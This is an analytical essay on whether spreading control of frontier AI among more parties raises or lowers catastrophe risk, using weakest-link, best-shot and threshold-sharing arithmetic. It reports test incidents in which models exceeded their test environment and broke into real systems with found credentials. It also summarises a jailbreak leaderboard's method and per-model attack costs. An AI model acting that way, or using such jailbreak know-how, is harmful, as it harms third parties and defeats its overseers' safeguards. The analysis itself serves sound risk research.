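# Weakest link, best shot and total effort: does spreading control of advanced AI make catastrophe more or less likely?

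## What can be spread, among whom, and against which threats

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are expensive to build, and only a few companies build them. Each company decides who may use its models and on what terms, and some publish a model for anyone to download. Researchers and governments disagree about whether this arrangement is safe. Some want fewer holders, perhaps a single national or international project, because every extra holder might make a mistake or let a model reach someone who would misuse it. Others worry more about what a single holder could do to everyone else.

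Is a catastrophe less likely if the most capable AI is held by one party, by five or by millions? A party here is any developer, government, custodian or partner that holds a model, has access to it or has a say over it.

### Weights, access and decisions

"Spreading AI" can mean spreading copies of a model, its use, or the power to make decisions about it. People can easily argue for one of these and think they have argued for another.

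A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. In practice they are a file. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Nobody can recall the file once it is out. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but the copies that other people have saved will still work.

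Access means being able to use a model that somebody else runs, and it comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale that begins with models no outsider can use. Next come chat applications, then programming interfaces, which let a customer's own software send requests, and then services that let customers retrain a model without receiving it. The scale ends with models whose weights are public, sometimes along with the training data and code. Until the weights are released, the developer can still watch for misuse, close an account or send a fix to every user at once.

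Two customers can also have different access to the same weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic offers Fable to all users, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but offers Mythos only to organisations that apply for it. In an earlier version, the safeguards passed Fable users' questions on certain topics to a less capable model, according to the launch notice, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

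The power to decide covers whether to train a model, whom to give it to, and when to change it or switch it off. It usually sits with whoever holds the weights, but it can sit elsewhere. Anthropic has in the past pulled Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, as Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, recounts. A government can issue a directive like that without having a copy of anything. (The suspension did not last: a notice on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, announces that access to Claude Fable 5 "has been restored".)

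Conversely, copies of a model can spread without spreading control over its use. Verified public-sector security teams in the United States can now use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud that Amazon runs, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). A model runs only where its weights are, so Amazon's data centres presumably hold a protected copy, but that need not give Amazon any say over what the model is for.

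Spreading decisions is also ambiguous. Giving five parties a say can mean that any one of them may go ahead alone or that any one of them may stop the rest, and these arrangements have nearly opposite effects.

### Five arrangements

Most proposals, and most of what exists already, come down to one of five arrangements or a mixture of them.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
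| One holder | One party | That party |
| Several developers | Each developer has its own model | Each developer, for its own model |
| Several custodians | Each custodian has a copy of the same model | Each custodian, unless they have agreed otherwise |
| Public release | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone, for their own copy |
| Threshold control (k-of-n) | One party, several parties, or no party on its own | At least k of the n parties, acting together |

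A single project could keep the only copy of a model's weights and still sell access to a billion people, or it could reserve the model for its own staff. The table leaves out access because, in every row except public release, the parties can make it as wide or as narrow as they like.

Five developers differ from five custodians in two ways. First, the developers have different models from separate training programmes, so a flaw in one may be absent from the others, whereas the custodians hold copies of one model and share all its flaws. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight). Agents that share a base model may fail in correlated ways, although there is little evidence of this so far from systems in use. Second, a thief who robs one custodian gets the model all five were guarding, while a thief who robs one developer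 gets only that developer's model, which may not be the best of the five.

Public release produces an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and two models that OpenAI released in August 2025. People often call such models "open source", but strictly that term usually also requires the training code and a permissive licence. The weights matter most for safety because they are enough to run and modify the model. Public release is also the only arrangement that cannot be reversed, and a single leaked or published copy can turn any of the other four into public release.

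Threshold control, or k-of-n control, means that at least k of n parties must act together before anything happens, as when a bank vault opens only if two managers turn their keys. The parties can apply the rule to a vote about releasing a model, or to a digital key needed to read the model's weights. It takes k parties to act and n − k + 1 to prevent action by refusing. With five parties and k = 2, any two can go ahead, and it takes four to stop them. If k is 4 instead, it takes four to go ahead, and any two can block. At k = 1 every party can act alone, and at k = n every party has a veto. A description of shared control therefore needs to give k as well as the number of parties.

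As of December 2026, a few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models, and each sets the rules for its own. Open-weight models are some months behind in capability. Some models, such as Mythos 5.2, are available only to partners the developer has approved. Governments have shown that they can have a model withdrawn, so they have a share in decisions even if they hold no weights.

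### Five threats

Misuse by outsiders is the most familiar threat. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally, and their examples include fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Their definition applies to any user, but it helps to separate outsiders from insiders, because a stranger with a paid account and the director of the company that built the model are in very different positions. Outsiders include customers, people who break into a customer's account, and people who download a public model.

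Theft means copying the weights without permission. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case, though intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. A thief would be in roughly the same position as the user of an open-weight model, able to remove the safeguards and unmonitored, but might have a more capable model. Theft does no damage by itself, but it adds a holder that nobody chose, so a model that had one holder might now have two.

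Release against the others' judgement happens when one party publishes or deploys a model that the other parties think unsafe. It may do so without malice, because it thinks the risk is lower than they do or fears that a competitor will release one first. If it publishes the weights, the others cannot undo the decision, however many they are.

Abuse by the holders occurs when people who legitimately control a model, such as a company director, a general or a president, use it to take power or harm others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no chapter on this. Its three categories of risk are malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, the last of which covers jobs and human autonomy. Safeguards against outsiders are little help here, because the holders set them.

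Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues define it a little more strongly, as systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It must have a tendency to use them that way. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for instance with permission to run code on cloud computers. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems did not meet the first condition, partly because they could not yet work on their own for long periods. That judgement is now dated, because in November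 Anthropic reported that its newest models had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out in a form that a computer can check.

Nobody has measured the relative size of these threats, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. The survey had three anonymous rounds, and between rounds the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. One question was how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave average probabilities of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power, and about 17% for competitive dynamics, the study's name for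 races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures, they gave averages of 12%, 11% and 7%.

These figures are averages of what experts believe, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and the survey's categories match the five threats only loosely. "Power centralization" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as outright abuse. The confidence intervals also overlap too much to support a ranking (roughly 15–28% for weapons and cyberattacks, 12–25% for power). The survey does suggest that experts take seriously both the main worry of people who want fewer holders and the main worry of people who want more, so neither side can win the argument simply by calling the other's threat negligible.

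### Why one answer may not fit all five

The effect of adding parties depends on the threat. If there are five developers instead of one, an outsider who wants help with a cyberattack has five services to try, and a thief has five targets. Any of the five management teams may also decide that its model is ready when the other four think it is not. But a developer that wanted to use its model to seize power would face four rivals with comparable models. For loss of control, it is hard to tell whether the risk rises or falls, because five projects have five chances to build a system that its operators cannot stop, but the other four systems may help contain it.

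It also matters what is spread. Opening a chat service to a billion people gives outsiders many more chances to misuse the model, but the weights stay where they were and the holder still makes all the decisions it made before. Requiring three of five governments to approve each major use of a single guarded model restrains the holders but does not make the weights any harder to steal.

Even the simple cases are complicated by how people react to the arrangement. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organisation Forethought looked at plans to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, into one project. It guesses that a merger would probably make it harder for China to steal the model weights, but might also prompt China to try harder. One cannot tell from the number of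 projects alone whether the extra protection would outweigh the extra effort to steal them.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which describes itself as a rough research note, finds it very unclear whether one project would be better than several. It tentatively guesses that one would be worse, because it would concentrate power. It also suggests that researchers would do better to improve whichever arrangement comes about than to push for a merger. Comparing one Western project with several is narrower than comparing control by one, five or millions of actors, and public release is a separate question. The paper's conclusion depends on how much weight it gives to the abuse of concentrated power relative to other threats. Someone who feared theft or hasty release more could accept most of the same observations and conclude that a single project would be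 better.

It is more orderly to take each threat separately and ask how the safety of the whole depends on the safety of the parts. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, takes three possible answers from the economics of public goods: overall safety may depend on everyone's combined effort, on the weakest party, or on the single best one.

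## Three rules for adding up many parties' safety

A public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it, such as a flood barrier that protects a whole town. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't add up that way. If each person looks after one link of a chain, the chain is only as strong as the worst link. If any one person's attempt could win a prize that everyone shares, only the best attempt counts.

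Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to computer systems, whose reliability often depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. It illustrates the rules with the walls of a city.

| Rule | Overall safety | The city |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, whose strength depends on the combined work of the builders |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | One wall of uneven height, which is only as good as its lowest point |
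| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters |

Here x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n parties, or how safe each of them is. Varian calls the combined figure F and assumes that the system works with probability P(F). This probability rises with F by smaller and smaller steps, so doubling the effort less than doubles the chance that the city holds out. Both economists mainly wanted to know how much effort people would choose to make under each rule, but the rules are useful even if one takes each party's safety as given.

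### Five developers, three answers

Suppose five AI developers have safety scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are made up.

| | Weakest link | Best shot | Total effort (average) | Total effort (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five as they stand | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| The worst improves by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| One of the best improves by 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
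| A sixth developer joins, scoring 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 4.2 |

Two people could agree on how safe each of these companies is and still disagree about whether the industry is safe, because one judges the industry by its least safe company and the other by its safest.

The three rules also imply different ways for a regulator to spend money. Under the weakest-link rule, the regulator can only improve safety by helping the developer that scores 0.3, until it reaches 0.8. At that point three developers tie for last place, and all three have to improve together. Under the best-shot rule, raising the worst developer from 0.3 to 0.85 would achieve nothing. Under the total-effort rule, an improvement is worth the same wherever it happens, so the regulator should buy it wherever it is cheapest.

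Adding a sixth developer with a score of 0.5 leaves the minimum and maximum unchanged, because 0.5 is neither the lowest score nor the highest. But the sum rises from 3.7 to 4.2, while the average falls from 0.74 to 0.70. People tend to treat the sum and the average as one rule because they always move together as long as the parties stay the same, but they can move in opposite directions when someone joins. The sum is the right measure if contributions add up, as when engineers at several companies look for flaws in the same piece of software. The average is right if the harm depends on what a typical party is like, for instance because customers choose a developer more or less at random.

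Under the weakest-link rule, overall safety equals that of the least safe developer, so adding a developer can lower it or leave it unchanged. Adding one can only raise safety or leave it unchanged under the best-shot rule, which counts only the safest developer. People who assume different rules will therefore disagree about whether a new developer could help or do harm before they know anything about the company.

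Real systems often fall between the rules. A correction under the same title, Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), gives a formula for the cases between a sum and a minimum. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and multiply each by a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, this is the weakest-link rule. With weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the five developers would score 0.57, which is between their minimum and their average. These weights might suit a threat from attackers who usually find the weakest target but sometimes attack a better-defended one.

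### When any one failure is enough

Saying that a system is "only as strong as its weakest link" is different from saying that a single failure would be a disaster, though people often use the phrase to mean the second. Suppose each party in a group has a 95% chance of getting through the year without a failure. The lowest of these chances is 95% whether the group has one party or fifty, but with fifty parties there are more opportunities for a failure.

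If each party fails with probability p, it holds out with probability 1 − p. If the failures are independent, meaning that one party's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, then all n parties hold out with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fails is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, the combined risk is 5% for one party, 22.6% for five, 40.1% for ten and 92.3% for fifty. It rises even though no party has become less careful. When p is small, the combined risk is roughly n times p, so for five parties together to be as safe as one was alone, each must cut its own risk to about a fifth, from 5% to 1.02%.

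The same method works for unequal parties. If the five developers' scores are their chances of avoiding a failure, the chance that all five avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 16%. The risk that at least one fails is therefore about 84%, whereas using the minimum would give 70%. Improving the worst developer by 0.1 is still by far the best of the changes in the table, and lowers the risk to 79%. But improving one of the best by 0.05 now helps a little, lowering it to 83.6%, and adding the middling newcomer, which made no difference to the minimum, raises it to 92%.

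The minimum is still exactly right in two cases. One is an attacker who makes a single attempt and knows who the weakest target is. The other is a single danger that strikes everybody at once, like a flood of unpredictable height that tops every wall lower than itself. At least one wall fails exactly when the lowest one does, because the failures overlap as much as they can. The 84% assumes that failures are independent, and that assumption accounts for the whole difference between 70% and 84%.

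### When it takes several failures

A single failure need not be enough, because the parties can arrange things so that a thief has to rob several of them. *On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) describes someone who keeps backups of a secret key in several safe deposit boxes. If each of n boxes holds a complete copy, the owner can lose all but one and still recover the key, but a thief needs to open only one. Alternatively, the owner can fill all but one of the boxes with random numbers, and the last with a number computed from those and the key. The thief then has to open every box, because any n − 1 of them reveal nothing about the key, but the owner loses the key if any one box is lost or destroyed.

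Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, had already found a way to choose any number in between. Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. If the owner wants any three custodians to be able to recover a secret number, the owner draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each custodian one other point on the curve. Three custodians can then reconstruct the parabola and read off where it crosses. Any two learn nothing useful, because for every possible crossing there is exactly one parabola through their two points. Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which makes every crossing equally likely. For an AI model, the secret would be the key to an encrypted file of weights, so the pieces can be tiny even if the file is huge.

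Now suppose that five custodians hold such pieces, and that each has a 5% chance of letting a thief in during some period. If the breaches are independent, the chance that the thief collects at least k pieces out of n is the sum of the chances of getting exactly k, exactly k + 1 and so on up to n:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j custodians out of n. For three out of five, there are 10 ways to pick three, 5 to pick four and 1 to pick all five, and their chances add up to 0.12%.

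The owners also worry about losing the use of the model, which happens when fewer than k custodians are left. A custodian might lose its piece, go bankrupt or refuse to cooperate, and this example assumes that each has the same 5% probability of doing so.

| Custodians who must act together (k, out of 5) | Chance that a thief gets the model | Chance that the owners lose the use of it |
|---|---|---|
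| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The theft and loss columns list the same values in opposite order. The custodians are the same in every row, yet the chance of theft varies by a factor of more than 700,000. Shamir recommends choosing n = 2k − 1, which for five custodians means k = 3. The owners can then recover the key after losing two pieces, even if a thief has stolen two of the remaining three. On these numbers, theft and loss are also both less likely than with a single custodian, who would carry a 5% risk of each.

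So whether five custodians form a weakest-link system depends on both the arrangement and the threat. If each has a full copy, one failure is enough for theft, but the model is destroyed only if all five fail. The group is therefore more vulnerable to theft than its weakest member alone, and less vulnerable to loss than its strongest member alone. If every custodian must take part, theft requires all five to fail, while one failure is enough to lose the model. Decisions to release a model also depend on the arrangement and the threat. One party's misjudgement can let out a dangerous model if each may act alone, or hold back a safe one if each has a veto.

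The rule can even differ between the two sides of one fight. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a contest in which the defenders are as good as their weakest member and the attackers are as good as their best. If both groups grow, the defenders are worse off, because extra members can only lower the defenders' minimum and raise the attackers' maximum.

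### What a common cause does to the numbers

All the small percentages in the table come from multiplying, and multiplying is only legitimate if the custodians fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of an event that exposes all five at once, such as a flaw in security software that they all use. This is a common cause. Either it happens, in which case the thief gets everything, or it doesn't, in which case the old calculation applies. For a thief who needs three of the five, the risk becomes

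1% + 99% × 0.12% ≈ 1.1%

That is nearly ten times the original figure. For a thief who needs all five, the risk rises from 0.00003% to 1%, more than 30,000 times as much. If one breach is enough, the system was already fragile and the risk barely rises, from 22.6% to 23.4%. A small common cause therefore matters most in a system that looked very safe, where it accounts for almost all the risk.

The common cause also changes which k is sensible. Without it, raising k from three to five cuts the risk of theft by a factor of several thousand. With it, the same step cuts the risk only from 1.1% to 1.0%, and raises the chance of losing the use of the model from 0.12% to at least 22.6%. The custodians would do much better to keep k at three and work on making the common cause less likely, since reducing its probability to 0.1% would bring the risk of theft down to about 0.2%.

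Engineers who design redundant safety equipment have long dealt with this problem. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), they most often use the beta factor, which is still the default in industrial standards such as IEC 61508. Beta is the share of each component's failure rate that comes from failures that take down the whole group, rather than that component alone. If 1 percentage point of each custodian's 5% comes from the common cause, beta is one fifth.

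If we split the 5% in this way instead of adding 1% on top, the risk that a thief gets three of five pieces is still about 1.1%. But the risk that at least one custodian fails is now 19.4%, lower than the 22.6% for independent custodians, because when failures bunch together, there are fewer separate occasions on which something goes wrong. If all five always failed together, the risk would be 5% whatever k was. So for a given level of individual care, dependence between the parties raises the risk when a disaster takes several failures and slightly lowers it when a disaster takes only one. A group of developers, any one of which could cause a catastrophe, would therefore be slightly safer if they all had the same weakness.

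For two parties, a single correlation is enough to do the calculation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the chance that both fail:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability that both parties fail if their failures are independent, and the second is the extra overlap, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures. Two custodians with a 5% risk each would both fail 0.25% of the time if they were independent, and 1.5% of the time at a correlation of 0.26. Two parties cannot fail together more often than the safer one fails.

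With more than two parties, knowing the correlation between each pair's failures is not enough to tell how many parties are likely to fail together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of a 30-component system, all with the same dependence between any two components. In the most severe scenario, the first breakdown takes out about 2 components on average under one model and 15 under another.

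### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Whether AI developers are independent is partly an empirical question. Researchers have made the most progress on studying the models' mistakes, which are the easiest part to count.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covers several hundred models and thousands of questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models and usually more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which come from companies with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87%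 of the questions that both missed.

Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points to the agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may partly be because a good model gets only the hard questions wrong, and a hard question may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement expected by chance from two models of a given accuracy, and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They also found that models asked to grade other models' answers give higher marks to models that resemble them. A developer that uses a competitor's model to check its own may therefore get a more lenient assessment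 than it realizes.

These models are old, but a much newer set shows a similar pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. If the models had erred independently, the chance of even one such shared failure would have been practically zero. A calculation that included every pairwise correlation still predicted only 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to a common component that no pairwise statistic can capture, in effect a set of problems that all the models fail together. The 1% event in the custodians' case works the same way. Because 17 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also not be real failures, since a faulty answer key would make every model look wrong together.

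Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether statements were true, using both the models' written answers and readings of their internal activity. They counted how often two models both accepted a false statement. Under one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. By the formula for two parties, correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. A second checker with a lower error rate can therefore be more useful than one whose errors are less correlated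 with the first checker's.

Choosing for diversity directly does somewhat better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers to open-ended prompts by testing how well one model's responses could be compressed using another's. They picked groups of five models that differed a lot and had each group vote on unrelated test questions. The groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally capable models. That is a real gain, but still far from what five independent voters would achieve. Tieman and Markou think the effect is modest partly because there is little diversity to choose from, even across 20 providers.

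They suspect that developers have converged on the same training data, designs and methods, and possibly on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation would be a particularly direct cause of shared mistakes, since a student model can pick up its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. But this is only their intuition, as they did not measure how much of the models' similarity comes from distillation. The near-perfect match between the Google and Writer models is suggestive at most.

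Some evidence, however, does not fit the idea that the best models must be the most alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that most of them deviated from the desired answers in nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. With only 62 tasks, the true correlation could easily be 0.3, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.9. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

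The versions were different, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. The correlation between two developers' models probably depends on what the models are doing, just as the right rule for adding up safety depends on the threat. Wrong answers on a mathematics test are weak evidence about whether two models would both help a terrorist, or whether training pressures that the developers share would make both models misaligned. They are hardly any evidence about whether two companies would have the same security weakness for a thief to exploit.

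### Shared suppliers

Looking at what the companies buy and from whom is more useful for that. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into outside organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 while the same contractor, Irregular, was testing their hacking skills. The developers had switched off some safeguards for the tests, which were supposed to run without internet access. Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, so the models could reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) explains that in one exercise the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model mistook the website for part of the exercise, exploited a basic weakness and used login details it found. Meta gave a similar account, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment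 and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to a misconfigured outside test environment.

These were accidents in testing, not thefts of weights. But they are a clear case of one supplier's mistake causing failures at three competing companies with separate models and security teams. Someone counting the developers would have expected three independent chances to avoid the failure.

One developer's failure can also make another's more likely. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model used an access token that another laboratory's AI agent had left exposed on the public internet. This affects the arithmetic in the same way as an outside event that hits both laboratories, because the second failure is no longer independent of the first.

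Software is probably the larger worry, because so many organisations install the same packages automatically. LiteLLM is an open-source tool, widely used by AI developers, that passes requests to different companies' models. In October 2026 an attacker distributed a malicious version that stole users' login details. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May and then failed to cancel. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud logins could access.

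In an earlier attack, intruders compromised a security scanner called Trivy, which LiteLLM's own systems installed automatically, and used it to get malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM. Those versions were available for only 40 minutes. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK estimates 2,500 organisations were exposed, possibly including Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Samsung. CloudSEK reconstructed that figure after the event and says it needs independent verification.

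Neither attack is known to have exposed a leading developer's weights, and neither provides a number to replace the made-up 1%. They do show that the number depends partly on when custodians install updates. Both malicious packages were gone within hours, so a custodian that waited a day before installing updates would have avoided them. Waiting is also risky, because some updates fix flaws that attackers already know about. But the custodians don't all have to make the same choice. If two of five install updates immediately and three wait, a bad update exposes two pieces of the key, and a thief who needs three still can't read the weights.

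## Misuse: when an attacker can choose among models

A person who asks one AI model for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal can ask another. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) studied this kind of choice in *Secure or Insure?*, a paper on the economics of computer security. They observe that many attackers on the internet don't care whose computers they break into. Someone who wants machines to send spam from, for example, will take the worst-protected ones and leave the rest alone. Total effort, weakest link and best shot don't describe this situation, so the paper adds a new rule, the weakest-target game.

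### The weakest target

Each player in the game begins with wealth M and loses L if an attack on it succeeds. Attacks arrive with probability p. Player i chooses how well to protect itself, from eᵢ = 0 to eᵢ = 1, at a cost of b per unit. (Players may also insure themselves, for instance by keeping backups, but the rule is easier to see without that.) Player i can then expect to end up with

M − pL − beᵢ, if no other player is less protected

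M − beᵢ, otherwise

Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, player i ends up with

M − pL(1 − min(e₁, …, eₙ)) − beᵢ

Suppose five players choose protection levels of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Under the weakest-link rule, each player expects to lose 0.7pL. In the weakest-target game, the player at 0.3 expects to lose pL and the other four lose nothing. Grossklags and colleagues also give a version in which protection still reduces the target's loss. In that version, the player at 0.3 expects to lose 0.7pL and the others again lose nothing.

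In the harsher version, the players never settle on fixed levels of protection. The least protected player can escape attack by protecting itself slightly better than the next player, who then has the same reason to add protection. For almost all values of the costs and losses, they spend more on protection than would be best for the group. A planner who could give orders would leave one player completely unprotected and have the others protect themselves just slightly better. The planner could do better still by setting up a honeypot, a decoy computer with nothing on it worth losing.

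This would be bad advice for AI misuse. If someone uses a poorly guarded model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer, while the model's developer may lose little besides some reputation. Other developers' safeguards don't protect the hospital, however good they are. The attacker chooses the least guarded model, as in the weakest-target game, but the harm falls on everyone, as under the weakest-link rule.

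The developer's incentives also matter, because the victim is someone else. *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents* (Grossklags et al., 2008) models players who differ in how much they stand to lose, and each player's choices depend on its own expected loss, pᵢLᵢ. A developer with a small expected loss has little reason of its own to stop being the weakest link.

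### The price of getting past the safeguards

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI ranks four models by what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. The models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the model behind Elon Musk's chatbot. All four are closed, meaning that their developers do not release the weights.

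*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The testers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and made 1,500 combinations of them, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they tried every combination on a few requests first and ran only the promising ones on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one subject.

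| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Grok's price for cyberattacks alone was $24. FAR.AI's announcement describes the $58 attack as working in every subject, but under the technical report's definition it only has to work in one.

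An attacker who can use any of the four models would pay $58, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do. If Grok's safeguards became as good as Claude's, the price would rise only to $278, because Gemini would then be the weakest. The attacker would have to pay more than $14,000 only if both improved. That seems feasible, since Timm and colleagues say that other developers already use defences against every kind of attack that succeeded, and FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard based on those defences. But it may take a while, because the best safeguards in the test took more than a year of repeated improvement. Between versions 4.3 and 4.5, Grok lost its weaknesses in biology but stayed about as weak, or got weaker, in the other four subjects.

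The dollar figures measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without the toolkit might pay much more, and one with experience might pay less, since more than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a particular model's replies, though these attacks are often more powerful. They also did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone. The software that judged the answers made mistakes, and in biology it missed a third of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised.

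A score of zero also does not mean that a model is secure, because an attacker needs only one combination that works. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so the random search alone cannot rule out that about 300,000 of them work. The expert's 500 failed attempts make that many unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller number.

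### Weak models matter only if they are capable enough

The least safe model in the world is probably some old chatbot that anyone can run on a laptop with no safeguards at all. It hardly matters, because it can't do much. So it is too simple to say that AI is only as safe as its weakest model. For a harm that requires a certain level of capability, c, the attacker has to choose among the models that reach it. If model i has capability Kᵢ and it costs gᵢ to get past its safeguards, the attacker pays

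cost(c) = the lowest gᵢ among models with Kᵢ ≥ c

Take four models, with made-up numbers:

| Model | Capability | Cost of getting past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $20,000 |
| B | 95 | $300 |
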